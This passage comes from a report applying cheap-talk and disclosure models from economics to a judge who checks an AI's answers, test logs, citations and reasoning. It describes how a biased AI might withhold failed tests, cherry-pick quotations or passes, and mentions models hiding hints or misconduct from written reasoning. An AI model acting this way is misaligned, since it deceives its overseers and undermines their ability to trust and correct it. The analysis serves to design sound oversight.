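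An AI that has produced two answers to a question can be in the same position as the last section's seller with two goods. Suppose that each answer's chance of being right is independent of the other's and equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The judge can use one answer, which is worth its chance of being right, or fall back on another method. The fallback is worth an amount between 0 and 1 that the judge knows and the AI does not. The AI gains 1 if the judge uses either answer.

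Without communication, the judge estimates both answers at 1/2, uses one of them half the time, and gets 0.625 on average. If the AI says which answer is more likely to be right, the judge's estimates become 2/3 for that answer and 1/3 for the other. The judge then uses the better answer two-thirds of the time and gets 0.722 on average. A judge who knew both chances exactly would average 0.75. The ranking alone therefore provides seven-ninths of the improvement that full information would bring, even though the AI doesn't care whether its answers are right.

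As before, the AI gains nothing by lying. The judge would ignore a claim that both answers are excellent, because the AI would always want to make that claim if the judge believed it. Saying that one answer is better is credible because it also lowers the judge's opinion of the other.

A ranking doesn't show whether either answer is any good. In 9% of cases, both answers have less than a 30% chance of being right, yet the judge still gives the one the AI named a 2/3 chance. This limitation persists with more answers. Chakraborty and Harbaugh prove that when the AI's payoff is a weighted sum of the judge's estimates of N items, the AI can reveal nearly everything about N − 1 dimensions. In the simplest case, where the weights are equal, the overall level stays hidden.

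The items could also be different features of one answer. Chakraborty and Harbaugh give the example of a defense attorney who stresses a client's good character and so seems less sure of his innocence. By the same logic, an AI might credibly tell a judge that its proof is more likely to be sound than new, even if it could not credibly claim that the proof is both.

### When the AI prefers one answer

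Suppose the AI gains 1.1 if the judge uses the second answer and 1 if the judge uses the first, and that the judge knows this. If the judge trusted the ranking as before, the AI would always name the second answer. In one equilibrium, the judge discounts the ranking, and the AI names the first answer only when it is more than about 2.1 times as likely to be right as the second, which happens 24% of the time. The judge then gives the first answer a 0.67 chance of being right. When the AI names the second, the judge gives it only a 0.61 chance. The judge therefore accepts the second answer less often, which offsets the AI's extra gain and makes it willing to follow the rule. The judge can expect 0.693, which preserves about 70% of the benefit of the honest ranking.

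Chakraborty and Harbaugh's main theorem covers much stronger preferences, provided that the AI's payoff changes smoothly with the judge's estimates. Each pair of chances is a point in a square, and a line through the center divides the points into two groups, one for each message. Rotating the line by half a turn swaps the groups, which reverses the AI's preference between the two messages, so the AI must be indifferent at some angle along the way. In their example, a news network gains more from playing up one scandal than another. When the network plays up a scandal, viewers raise their estimate of its seriousness only slightly if it is the network's favorite, and substantially if it is the other one.

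Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, found that, in general, a sender of this kind gains credibility by "degrading self-serving information". In their leading example, a think tank advises a lawmaker on two reforms, exactly one of which is good. The lawmaker needs to be at least 75% sure that a reform is good to pass it. The think tank gains 1 if the first reform passes, 2 if the second passes and nothing from the status quo. It recommends the second reform whenever that reform is good and a third of the time when it isn't. A recommendation for the second reform therefore leaves the lawmaker exactly 75% sure and equally willing to pass it or keep the status quo, and the lawmaker passes it half the time. The think tank therefore expects to gain 1 from either recommendation.

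The same reasoning applies to the case in the last section where exactly one of two answers is correct and the judge needs a belief of 2/3 to accept. When the AI had no favorite, it could name the correct answer honestly and the judge gained 1. If the AI slightly prefers the second answer, fully honest naming breaks down, but the judge can still gain something. The AI can name the second answer whenever it is correct and half the time when it isn't, so that the judge's belief in the second answer is exactly 2/3 when the AI names it. The judge breaks even on those recommendations and gains 1 only when the AI names the first answer, which happens a quarter of the time, so the overall gain is 0.25.

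That figure is the same whether the AI's preference is 10% or a tenth of a percent, because the AI knows the judge's threshold. To cancel the AI's preference, the judge must sometimes reject the favorite answer, and a sensible judge will do that only at an exact tie. In the earlier example, the AI didn't know how good the judge's fallback was, so giving a slightly lower estimate made acceptance only slightly less likely, and a small preference did limited damage. A judge may do better by not letting the AI know exactly how much persuasion is needed.

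Rankings can also go wrong when the AI has no favorite but the judge does. In *Pandering to Persuade*, Che and colleagues study an adviser who agrees with the decision-maker about which option is best but is keener to see some option chosen rather than none. If the adviser always named the best option, recommendations for some options would impress the decision-maker more than recommendations for others, so the adviser recommends the impressive ones too often. An AI choosing between a conventional answer and an odd one would lean toward the conventional one if the judge were readier to accept it, even when the odd one was more likely to be right.

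### When the judge does not know the preference

These equilibria all rely on the judge knowing what the AI prefers. Suppose instead that only the AI knows its extra gain from the second answer, which could be any number between −0.01 and 0.01. At most one value would leave the AI indifferent between its two recommendations. With any other value, it recommends the answer it prefers, however likely each is to be right, so the judge learns something about the AI's preference but nothing about which answer is right.

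Barton (2022), in *Robust Communication*, proves a general version of this result. When the sender's preferences are unrelated to what is good for the receiver, persuasion is impossible if those preferences are even slightly private. Levy and Razin, in *Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, reach a similar conclusion by extending Crawford and Sobel's model to many dimensions. They find that when the conflict of interest is large enough, communication that influences the decision depends on knife-edge assumptions.

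Chakraborty and Harbaugh show that communication survives if the AI might have any of a few possible preferences, as long as it knows about more items than there are preferences. It also survives if the judge is nearly certain which preference the AI has. In the case that Levy and Razin study, they show that what the AI could gain by lying shrinks toward zero as its bias grows, so a tiny penalty for lying would be enough to keep it honest. These results are compatible with the pessimistic one, because a perfect optimizer would exploit an advantage too small to overcome even a faint reluctance to lie. But an AI that developers have trained in ways they only partly understand could have many slightly different leanings, and the pessimistic result seems more relevant there.

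Barton also shows that a little concern for the truth can restore communication. In the example with two answers, suppose the AI also gains 0.1 times the chance that the answer the judge uses is right, and still has a hidden preference of up to 0.01 in either direction. The AI then names the better answer whenever the two answers' chances of being right differ by more than 0.1, which happens 81% of the time. Dividing both the 0.1 weight and the 0.01 preference by a hundred would not change this. Acceptance is equally likely whichever answer the AI names, so its concern for the truth can be tiny compared with its wish for acceptance. That concern only has to outweigh the AI's private reasons for preferring one answer.

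Barton finds that a sender's empathy helps communication when the receiver chooses an amount and the sender wants an extreme one, as with a broker who profits from large trades in either direction. When the options differ in kind, empathy can prevent communication that would have been possible with an indifferent sender. This can happen with an insurance broker who would like to sell the policy with the most coverage.

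## What changes when the AI can prove its claims?

In the last two sections, the AI could send any message regardless of the truth, which limited what the judge could learn. Requiring evidence for claims removes some of that freedom. Suppose an AI has written a program and run four checks on it. The program passed between 0 and 4 checks, and the judge considers all five totals equally likely. The AI can prove the total by handing over the test log, which it cannot alter, or it can say nothing. The judge estimates the total, and the AI wants that estimate to be as high as possible.

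If this AI could only talk, it would always claim four passes, so the judge's estimate would stay at the average of 2. The judge learns the exact total every time when the AI can show the log, even though the AI still wants the same thing.

### How silence comes to mean the worst

Suppose the judge at first keeps its estimate of 2 when the AI stays silent. An AI with three or four passes does better by showing the log, so silence can come only from an AI with 0, 1 or 2 passes, and the judge's estimate after silence falls to 1. Now an AI with two passes also gains by showing the log. Only an AI with 0 or 1 passes would then stay silent, so the estimate falls to 0.5. That gives an AI with one pass a reason to show the log too. Only an AI with no passes stays silent, and the judge's estimate after silence is 0.

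Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains unraveling with a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller cannot lie but can be vague. A buyer who reads "at least six apples" on a box should expect exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". The buyer should expect a box with no label to be empty.

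*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same conclusion without the rounds, using a proof that Milgrom credits in essence to Grossman. The AI can always prove its total, so in equilibrium the judge's estimate is never below the truth. But a judge who uses Bayes' rule is right on average, so the estimates must average 2, as the totals do. Since no estimate is too low and the average is correct, no estimate can be too high.

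### Skepticism in place of shared interests

That proof doesn't assume that the AI cares about the judge, and it holds whatever the size of the AI's bias. Cheap talk about a single answer, by contrast, was useful only when the two sides' interests were close enough. With a bias of 0.12, cheap talk left the judge with an expected loss of 0.035, which would fall to zero if the AI could prove its chance of being right.

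Once the AI can prove its claims, how much the judge learns depends on the judge's skepticism and no longer on shared interests. Under what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", the judge assumes that anything withheld is as unfavorable as the evidence allows. Grossman gave the seller the strongest possible reason to conceal by assuming a monopolist who will never deal with the buyer again, and found that even this seller discloses everything.

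Babbling is also harder to sustain when the seller can prove its claims. Milgrom points out that there is still an equilibrium, in a weak sense, in which the buyer ignores every report and the seller therefore reports nothing useful. But it depends on the buyer ignoring conclusive proof if the seller ever produces it, much as if a judge saw a log with four passes and kept estimating 2 for no reason. Milgrom therefore uses a stricter definition of equilibrium that excludes such behavior.

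Being able to prove its claims doesn't help the AI on average, because the judge's average estimate is 2 whether the AI always shows the log or never does. An AI with no passes would be better off if logs did not exist, but it cannot stop the judge from asking why it hasn't shown one. If the judge didn't ask, and still estimated 2 when no log was shown, an AI with 0 or 1 passes would keep hiding its log. Experiments discussed later in the report test how far people conclude that an AI that shows no log had few passes.

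The argument also assumes that a proof exists for whatever the AI would like to claim, and that the AI loses nothing by supplying it. It assumes that the judge understands the proof, knows the AI has it, and knows which way the AI wants to push the estimate. An AI's explanation can fail to meet any of these five conditions, and the damage depends on which one fails.

### Correct answers that have no proof

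In the running example, six in ten of the AI's answers are correct. If every correct answer had a proof, the judge could earn the full 0.6 by accepting the answers the AI proves and treating the rest as wrong. This would not require proofs that the wrong answers are wrong.

Now suppose that only half of the correct answers have a proof. Of every 100 answers, 30 are correct with a proof, 30 are correct without one, and 40 are wrong. The AI proves what it can. Of the 70 answers it leaves unproved, 30 are correct, so the judge believes each has a 30/70, or about 0.43, chance of being correct. That is well below the 2/3 needed to accept. The judge accepts the 30 proved answers, rejects the rest and earns 0.3 per answer on average.

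When the same AI could only talk, the judge earned 0, so partial proof is a large improvement. But the judge still rejects 30 correct answers. The judge can't recover them by being skeptical, because the AI has no way to show how they differ from the wrong ones. In this example, the judge's gain is 0.6 times the share of correct answers the AI can prove, so tools that increase that share help the judge in direct proportion.

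It also matters which answer to a question can be proved. One crashing input proves that a program has a bug, but no single input proves that it has none. An AI that wants the judge to accept its program therefore has conclusive evidence only against its own case. It will withhold any crashing input it finds, and the judge will learn nothing unless someone else produces one. This is one reason to consider adding a second AI with opposed interests.

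Grossman offers a partial substitute for proof. A car maker can't easily show a buyer how well it built a car, but both can see whether the car breaks down, so the maker can offer a warranty. In his model, buyers take anything short of a full warranty as a sign that the seller is trying to mislead them. An AI's developer could similarly promise to pay the judge 2 whenever an accepted answer turned out to be wrong. If acceptance is worth only 1 to the developer, it would offer this guarantee on the answers it knew to be correct and no others. This is close to the penalty k from earlier, except that the sender decides for each answer whether to risk it. Both cover only the errors that are discovered.

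### When proving a claim is expensive

A proof may exist but not be worth supplying. Translating an argument into Lean takes computing time and sometimes human labor, and a complete log could reveal methods that a developer wants to keep from competitors. Robert Verrecchia added a fixed cost of this kind to the disclosure model in 1983. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) restates his model in a general form, where the sender discloses only if the value it can prove, minus the cost, is at least as high as the value the market assigns when the sender stays silent.

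As in the last section, the state is a chance of being right that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Suppose the AI's score is the judge's estimate of that chance, minus a fixed penalty if the AI proves the value. If it proves only values above some cutoff, the judge's estimate after silence is half the cutoff. At the cutoff, proving and staying silent must give the same score, so the cutoff minus the penalty equals half the cutoff, and the cutoff is twice the penalty. With a penalty of 0.1, the AI proves any value above 0.2 and stays silent about the rest, and the judge's estimate after silence is 0.1. With a penalty of 0.5 or more, the AI never proves anything.

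When proving a claim has a cost, silence is weaker evidence of a bad answer, because the judge can't tell the worst answers from the mediocre ones that weren't worth proving. The share of values the AI hides depends on how uncertain the judge was to begin with. If the state could be anywhere from 0 to 2, the cutoff would still be 0.2, but the AI would hide a tenth of the possible values instead of a fifth.

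Bertomeu and colleagues show that a disclosure cost does not always stop unraveling, although accounting researchers often write as if it did. In the example with four checks, suppose that showing the log reduces the AI's payoff by 0.4 of a pass. An AI with one pass gets 0.6 by showing the log, which is more than the 0.5 it could get by staying silent, so only an AI with no passes stays silent, just as before.

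At a cost of 0.6 there are two equilibria. If the judge reads silence as 0, an AI with one pass shows the log and gets 0.4. If the judge reads silence as 0.5, the same AI stays silent, which makes 0.5 the correct reading. Bertomeu and colleagues argue for the second equilibrium, which has less disclosure. In the first, an AI could say, "Read this as coming from an AI with no passes or one." The judge has reason to believe this, because both of those AIs would benefit from being believed and no other AI would. If they are right, a judge shouldn't count on reading silence as 0 just because that reading would be self-fulfilling.

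A reader also should not dismiss every result that lacks a Lean version, because formalizing a true result takes effort and is not always possible. Most of the main results that OpenAI released in October had no Lean version. If every true result could be formalized without effort, that omission would be strong evidence of error. But some of those results are probably true and had not yet been formalized, and a reader would need to know how much effort formalization took to estimate how many.

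### When the AI may have no evidence

The judge may also be unsure whether the AI has any evidence to show. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing what the firm later earns. One of his answers is that investors can't tell a manager who is hiding a forecast from one who never made one.

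Let the state again be anywhere from 0 to 1, and suppose that the AI has proof of it with probability 1/2 and otherwise knows nothing. Showing the proof carries no direct penalty. If the judge's estimate after silence were 0.5, the AI would hide any value below 0.5. A skeptical judge would allow for this and lower the estimate to about 0.417. An AI with proof of a value between 0.417 and 0.5 would then disclose it, and the estimate would fall again and settle at about 0.414.

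To find the stopping point exactly, call the cutoff t. The AI is indifferent at the cutoff, so t must also be the judge's estimate after silence. Silence comes from an AI without evidence half of the time, with an average state of 1/2. It comes from an AI that is hiding something with probability t/2, with an average state of t/2. Weighting the two gives

t = (1/2 × 1/2 + t/2 × t/2) / (1/2 + t/2)

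which simplifies to t² + 2t − 1 = 0, so t = √2 − 1, or about 0.414. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski (2012), in *Why managers with low forecast precision select high disclosure intensity*, set out the general equation, which Jung and Kwon derived in 1988. For a state spread evenly between 0 and 1, and evidence that exists with probability e, its solution is √(1 − e) / (1 + √(1 − e)).

| Chance that the AI has evidence | Values it hides | Judge's expected loss | Loss if the AI showed all its evidence |
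|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | below 0.414 | 0.057 | 0.042 |
| 0.90 | below 0.240 | 0.019 | 0.008 |
| 0.99 | below 0.091 | 0.003 | 0.001 |

An AI that has evidence 99% of the time can still hide the worst 9% of results, because the judge cannot tell whether it is concealing evidence or has none. When evidence is available 90% of the time, concealment more than doubles the judge's loss. It also hurts an AI that really has no evidence, which deserves an estimate of 0.5 but gets 0.414 when evidence is available half of the time and 0.24 when it is available 90% of the time.

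These figures are for an AI that wants the highest possible estimate. A mildly biased AI, with a bias of 0.12 and evidence half of the time, hides only values between about 0.23 and 0.47. It proves lower values because silence would lead the judge to overestimate them by more than the AI wants. Once the bias exceeds about 0.21, the AI hides everything below 0.414, as it would if its bias were unlimited.

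Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2016), in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, find the same pattern more generally. The sender's loyalty does not affect what it discloses when the judge knows that the sender is informed. If the judge does not know whether the sender is informed, loyalty matters when the hidden values lie in the middle of the range, but not when they reach the end of it. A judge choosing between two strongly biased AIs should therefore choose the one that more often has evidence, even if it is more biased.

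Bertomeu and colleagues combine Verrecchia's costs and Dye's missing evidence in one model. The two had long looked like separate theories, and Verrecchia (2001) wrote in *Essays on Disclosure* that the field had no unifying theory he felt comfortable naming. In the combined model, the sender has a random cost of disclosure that only the sender knows. If the cost is always the same, the result is Verrecchia's model. If it is either zero or infinite, the result is Dye's, because an infinite cost prevents disclosure just as having no evidence does. Bertomeu and colleagues fitted the model to company earnings forecasts and estimated that the costs were high on average and varied a good deal.

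An AI's situation is probably closer to this mixture than to either pure case. Some of its claims can be checked quickly, others would take hours to demonstrate, and some can't be proved at all. The AI usually knows better than the judge which are which.

### "The test failed" and "no test was possible"

The accept-or-reject judge faces a practical version of Dye's problem. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time. Without evidence, the judge accepts every answer and earns 0.7. For half of the AI's answers, whether right or wrong, there is a test that always gives the correct verdict. The AI runs the test whenever there is one and can show the judge the result.

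If the judge can see which answers have a test, the AI's silence about one of them means that answer failed its test. The judge rejects the failures, which are 5% of all answers, and accepts the rest. The expected gain rises to 0.8.

If the judge can't see which answers have a test, the AI can present a failure as a case where no test was possible. Of every 100 answers, 45 come with a passing result. The other 55 come with no result, and they include 45 correct and 5 wrong answers that had no test, plus 5 that failed. When the AI shows no result, the probability that the answer is correct is therefore 45/55, or about 0.82, so the judge should accept it. This means the judge also accepts every failed answer and earns 0.7, the same as with no test.

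Making more answers testable would change the problem but not solve it. If 80% of answers had a test, the judge's belief that a silent answer is correct would drop to about 0.64, just under the threshold for accepting it. The judge would then reject every silent answer, including the correct ones that had no test, which make up 18 of every 100 answers overall. The judge would earn 0.72, while one who knew which answers were testable would earn 0.86.

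Milgrom rules this out by explicitly assuming that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know" as well as the facts themselves. For an AI, that means a record, kept by something other than the AI, of which tests existed, which ones ran and how each ended. If the AI writes the record, it can leave things out, and its claim that no test was possible is only cheap talk.

Recording that a test took place may not be enough, because tests can be inconclusive. Hummel and colleagues describe a seller who tests a product and usually learns its quality but occasionally learns nothing. The seller announces good results and says nothing about bad ones, so even a buyer who watched the test being run could not tell a bad result from an inconclusive one without seeing it. They also give the example of Alberto Gonzales, the US Attorney General, who told senators 64 times in a four-hour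 hearing in 2007 that he could not recall the answer. The senators could check facts he stated, but not whether he remembered the answer.

Being able to hide failures can also change how an AI does the work. In *Disclosure and Choice*, Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014) consider an agent who picks a project before deciding what to reveal about it. Suppose the agent is an AI choosing between a careful method, which always produces an answer worth 4, and a showy one, which produces an answer worth 6 half of the time and 0 otherwise. The judge can't see which method the AI used, and the AI has proof of the result half of the time. The AI wants the judge's estimate of the answer's worth to be as high as possible.

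A judge who expected the careful method would take silence to mean an answer worth 4. An AI that secretly used the showy method could then prove the 6s and stay silent about the 0s, raising the judge's average estimate to 4.5. So the judge can't keep expecting the careful method. In the only equilibrium, the AI uses the showy method, the judge knows it, and the average estimate is 3. The AI would have done better with no control over what the judge saw. Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that a sender can lose up to half of its best possible payoff this way. A complete record of results would therefore inform the judge and also remove the AI's reason to use the showy method.

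### More evidence than the judge can follow

Evidence that the judge can't understand is no more convincing than talk. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who has done important research on ulcers, but explaining it properly to a patient might require four years of medical training. The doctor could simply say "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", but the patient couldn't verify it. A more capable AI will often be in the same position. A formal proof helps because the judge only has to run the proof checker and understand the statement being proved, though it can be hard to tell whether that statement matches the original question.

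A judge may also be able to understand any piece of evidence but have time for only a few. Milgrom studies a buyer who can take in only some of the facts a seller can prove. In one equilibrium, the seller always presents the most favorable ones, and the buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst fact presented.

Impressive evidence can be worth very little when the AI chooses what to prove. Suppose an answer has ten parts, each with an independent quality score that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the answer's overall quality is the average of the ten. The judge has time to check three parts, so the AI picks the three best and proves that they score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The other seven must then score below 0.7, with an expected average of 0.35. The judge should therefore estimate the overall quality at 0.485, slightly below the 0.5 expected before seeing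 any evidence, because the three best scores in an average answer would be slightly higher than these.

That correction depends on knowing how many parts there are. A judge who thought the answer had only three parts would estimate 0.8. Similarly, an AI's report of three successful runs of an experiment is much weaker evidence if it ran the experiment thirty times. The judge needs to know what the AI could have shown, which again requires a record the AI doesn't control. The next section discusses how much of the evidence a judge should check.

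### When the judge does not know which way the AI leans

To read silence skeptically, the judge also has to know which result is worst for the AI. In the example with four checks, that was no passes, because the AI wanted a high estimate. But an AI might prefer to look weak, for example if developers placed tighter restrictions on models that did well.

Suppose the AI is equally likely to want a high estimate or a low one, and only the AI knows which. If the judge estimates 2 when the AI stays silent, an AI that wants a high estimate proves totals of 3 and 4 and hides 0 and 1. An AI that wants a low estimate does the opposite. The hidden totals average 2, so the judge's estimate is correct on average and unraveling never starts. The judge fails to learn the total in at least 40% of cases, even though the AI could always have proved it without effort. If the judge had known which estimate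 the AI wanted, it would have learned the total from the same log every time.

A judge can learn just as little when the AI's aim is known but silence serves that aim equally well in every state. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (Gieczewski and Titova, 2026) describes a centrist incumbent who knows whether a left-wing or a right-wing challenger would be better for a voter, and who can prove it or say nothing. The voter gets 1 from the better challenger, 0 from the other and 0.9 from keeping the incumbent. The voter will therefore vote the incumbent out if they learn which challenger is better, and otherwise keep the incumbent.

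In theory the voter could force the incumbent to reveal which challenger is better by always reading silence as a sign that it is, say, the right-wing one. An incumbent who stayed silent would then lose the election whichever challenger was better. Gieczewski and Titova find this implausible, because the incumbent has the same reason to stay silent in both cases. The incumbent could point this out, and the voter would have no good reply. Similarly, suppose an AI wants a judge to keep relying on it, but one of two specialists would serve the judge better. The AI could stay silent about which one and make the same argument.

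Full disclosure also requires a worst case that the judge can assume when the sender stays silent. Hummel and colleagues prove that full disclosure fails when the sender wants a higher estimate and the state has no lower limit. Whatever the judge estimates after silence, some states are worse, and a sender in one of those states prefers to say nothing. The judge can assume the worst about the number of checks an answer passed, because that number can't go below zero, but the harm from accepting an answer may have no limit, and then there is no worst case to assume.

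## Which parts of an AI's explanation can be checked, and how much checking is enough?

The AI in the last section had a test log it could not alter, so it could only prove a claim or stay silent. An ordinary explanation mixes statements the judge can check with statements the judge can't. In one paragraph about a computer program, an AI may state its confidence, describe its reasoning, cite the documentation, quote a line from it and report that the tests passed. For each statement, the judge can ask whether the AI could have written the same thing if its answer were wrong, and whether the judge would notice.

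*Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2004) gives the example of a sales agent who hands a manager a formal forecast and adds a remark such as "I hope I haven't over-forecasted as usual". Falsifying the forecast takes work, because the agent has to adjust the numbers in all the right places. The manager should read the remark differently, because the agent can make it without any work or support.

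### What each kind of content rules out

Stated confidence doesn't rule out any answer, because a model can write "I am 95% sure" about all of them. A judge can check such figures only by comparing them with results over many answers. An appeal to expertise, such as "specialists agree on this", is no more informative unless it names something the judge can look up.

A citation names a source, and the judge can check whether that source exists, but an AI can cite a real source for a claim the source doesn't make. A judge who counts citations without opening them learns no more from them than from a confident tone. A verbatim quotation is harder to fake, because a program can search the source for the exact words. Some of the debate experiments discussed later include this check.

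An AI's statement that all the tests passed is cheap talk on its own. If the judge runs the tests, the result is evidence, but only that the program passes those tests, which the AI may have written itself and made easy.

A counterexample can be conclusive even if the judge doesn't know how the AI found it. For example, the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n holds from n = 0 to 39 but fails at n = 40. An AI can show this by pointing out that the value at 40 is 1,681, or 41 × 41, which anyone can confirm with simple arithmetic. But like the crashing input in the last section, a counterexample can only refute a claim, and most answers need evidence in their favor.

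A full derivation can give that support, and a judge who can follow every step does not have to trust the AI. It is also the hardest content to check, because even one false step in forty invalidates it.

### The same derivation before two judges

Suppose the AI in the running example, which is right 60% of the time, gives a derivation with every answer. Every derivation of a wrong answer contains a flaw, and a specialist judge finds it 80% of the time. For this judge, then, the share of wrong answers that come with a convincing explanation, q, is 0.2. The judge gains 0.44 on average, out of a possible 0.6.

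A novice reading the same derivations finds only 10% of the flaws, so q is 0.9. When the novice finds no flaw, their belief that the answer is correct rises from 0.60 to 0.625, which is still below the 2/3 needed to accept. The novice therefore rejects everything and gains 0. Derivations that are strong evidence for the specialist are little better than cheap talk for the novice.

Whether checking is worthwhile depends on effort as well as skill. If reading a derivation took the specialist effort worth 0.5, that would outweigh the 0.44 gained from reading it, and the specialist would do better to reject the answer unread. In *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, the effort of checking depends on how well the user knows the subject and how familiar they are with AI. By that reasoning, the people who most need an explanation often find it hardest to check.

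### True quotations that mislead

Checking that a quotation is accurate doesn't show that it is representative. Suppose a long document contains ten passages that bear on a question, and each supports the AI's answer with probability 0.8 if the answer is correct and 0.2 if it is wrong. This example treats the passages as independent to keep the arithmetic simple.

A judge who picks one of the document's ten passages at random and finds that it supports the answer should raise the belief that the answer is correct from 0.60 to 0.86. But if the AI chooses the passage, the judge learns only that at least one of the ten supports the answer. Almost all correct answers have such a passage, and so do 89% of wrong ones. The belief therefore rises only to 0.63, and the judge should reject the answer even though the quotation is genuine.

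The judge also cannot always assume that the AI has quoted its best passage. *Selected Facts* models a sender who chooses which true fact to reveal, and finds that in the sender's best equilibrium, the sender does not always reveal the strongest fact in its favor. The receiver therefore has to allow that the sender may be understating its case. It is more reliable for the judge to pick some passages independently, or at least to read the text around the quotation.

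### Reports of the AI's own reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and most will describe it afterwards if asked. A judge can check the text's claims about the subject like any other derivation. The text also implies that the model reached its answer by these steps. The judge can't check that by reading, because the same text could accompany an answer the model reached in some other way.

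Researchers have tested whether a model's explanation matches its reasoning by slipping a hint toward a particular answer into a question. If the model switches to the hinted answer, an accurate explanation should mention the hint. In 2025 experiments, models trained to reason at length often left the hint out and gave a different argument for the answer. Other work from that year found that a model's written steps revealed more about how it reached its answer when the problem was too hard to solve without them. But when developers penalized a model during training for reasoning that revealed misconduct, it could learn to leave out the revealing parts and continue the misconduct.

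A judge who only wants to know whether an answer is correct may not need an accurate account of how the AI reached it. Whether a proof is valid, for example, doesn't depend on how the AI found it. The account matters when the argument depends on something the AI says it did, such as comparing three sources and finding that they agreed. The judge then needs the sources or a record of the search, because the AI's description of the comparison is cheap talk.

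### How often the judge has to check

A judge who can't check everything may still be able to make lying unprofitable. Suppose an AI with a wrong answer gains V if it presents the answer as correct and the judge accepts it. With probability p, the judge catches the lie, and the AI loses L instead. Lying then earns (1 − p)V − pL on average, while admitting the error earns 0. Lying stops paying when

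p(V + L) ≥ V

With V = 1 and L = 4, p has to be at least 0.2, so catching one lie in five is enough.

*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* includes this condition in a model of AI agents that audit one another, with a further term for the effort of writing an explanation. If a misleading explanation takes more effort than an honest one, slightly less detection is enough. (The paper prints this term with its sign reversed, which would make extra effort an advantage for the liar.)

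The condition is a little easier to meet than the one in the section on cheap talk, where the judge discovered errors only after accepting them. An AI caught before acceptance incurs the penalty and also loses the gain. If the judge catches one lie in ten, the penalty L has to be 9 instead of 10.

Here p is the fraction of answers the judge checks, multiplied by the chance that a check finds an error when there is one. If the judge checks 30% of answers and each check finds an error half the time, p is only 0.15. A weak judge can't always make up for poor checks by doing more of them. If its checks find fewer than one error in five, p stays below 0.2 even when it checks every answer.

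A judge can check a long derivation by reading a random sample of its steps. Suppose one of 40 steps is false and the judge would recognize the mistake on reading it. Reading eight steps chosen at random gives a 20% chance of finding the mistake, which is just enough when L is 4. If the AI chooses the eight steps, it could leave out the false one.

Checks can also fail correct answers. Suppose the judge checks a quarter of all answers, and a check fails 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the correct ones. A penalty of 4 still deters lying, and the AI's expected gain from presenting a correct answer is still 0.875. If checks failed correct answers as often as wrong ones, any penalty large enough to deter lying would also remove the AI's gain from presenting correct answers.

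### Whether the judge will really check

Checking takes effort, and a threat to check is useful only if the AI expects the judge to carry it out. Suppose that V is 1 and L is 4, and that a check always gives the right verdict but lowers the judge's payoff by 0.1. If the AI never lied, the judge would have no reason to check, and the AI could then lie safely.

In equilibrium, the AI presents about 8% of its wrong answers as correct, and at that rate the judge does equally well by checking an answer or accepting it unchecked. The judge checks 20% of the answers presented as correct, and at that rate the AI does equally well by lying or admitting an error. The judge earns about 0.54 on average. If the judge could commit to checking slightly more than 20% of those answers, even after a long run without a lie, the AI would not lie and the judge would earn about 0.59. An organization could make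 that commitment by having a program pick answers for review at random, so that nobody can skip the checks when things seem to be going well.

### Exaggerations that cost something

An AI that reports its chance of being right can exaggerate by a little or a lot, whereas presenting a wrong answer as correct is an all-or-nothing lie. Kartik's 2008 paper on lying costs extends Crawford and Sobel's model with a cost that grows with the size of the lie. Random audits could create such a cost if the penalty rose steeply with the size of the misreport.

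In the main example of Kartik's paper, the state s is again equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the AI wants the judge's estimate to be s + b. The AI reports a figure r, and its loss is the usual one plus a lying cost of w(r − s)², where w is the weight of that cost. The table shows the case where b = 0.3 and w = 1.

| True chance of being right | Figure the AI reports | Judge's estimate |
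|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 to 1 | 1 | 0.80 |

With a bias of 0.3 and no penalty for lying, the judge would learn nothing from the AI's reports and would have an expected loss of 0.083. With the penalty in this example, the expected loss is only about 0.005. When the true chance is below about 0.6, each value leads to a different report, so a judge who knows the AI's incentives can work out the true chance from the report.

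The exaggeration deceives no one in this range, but the AI still incurs a penalty for it. If an AI with a 50% chance of being right reported 0.5, the judge would assume the usual exaggeration and estimate 0.26. The AI therefore has to exaggerate for the judge's estimate to be accurate.

Near the top of the scale, the AI has no higher figures left to report, so every AI with a true chance above about 0.6 reports 1, and the judge can't tell them apart. As with cheap talk, the most confident report is therefore the least precise. Kartik shows that some of this bunching remains however high the lying cost is.

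In this example, reports convey information whenever b is less than w + 1/4, while cheap talk does so only when b is less than 1/4. A heavier penalty for misreporting brings reports closer to the truth. As the penalty shrinks toward zero, almost every AI reports the maximum, and only uncheckable remarks can still convey anything. Kartik points out in an earlier paper that identical reports do not prove that communication is poor, because the accompanying remarks may differ. If an AI claims to be 99% sure of everything, its caveats may still help a reader, as long as its bias is small enough for cheap talk to work.

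Gullible judges can discourage an AI from exaggerating, just as a penalty for lying can. Suppose an AI wants judges to overestimate its chance of being right by 0.1, and some judges take its figures at face value. If the true chance is 0.5, the AI wants them to believe 0.6, but a report of 1 would make the gullible judges believe 1.

### A judge who can check only one claim

Some judges cannot impose a penalty beyond rejecting the answer, so L = 0. The deterrence condition then requires p = 1, so a judge who can check only part of an answer will make some mistakes. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) look for the rule that makes mistakes least likely when a listener can check just one fact and the speaker always wants the listener to accept.

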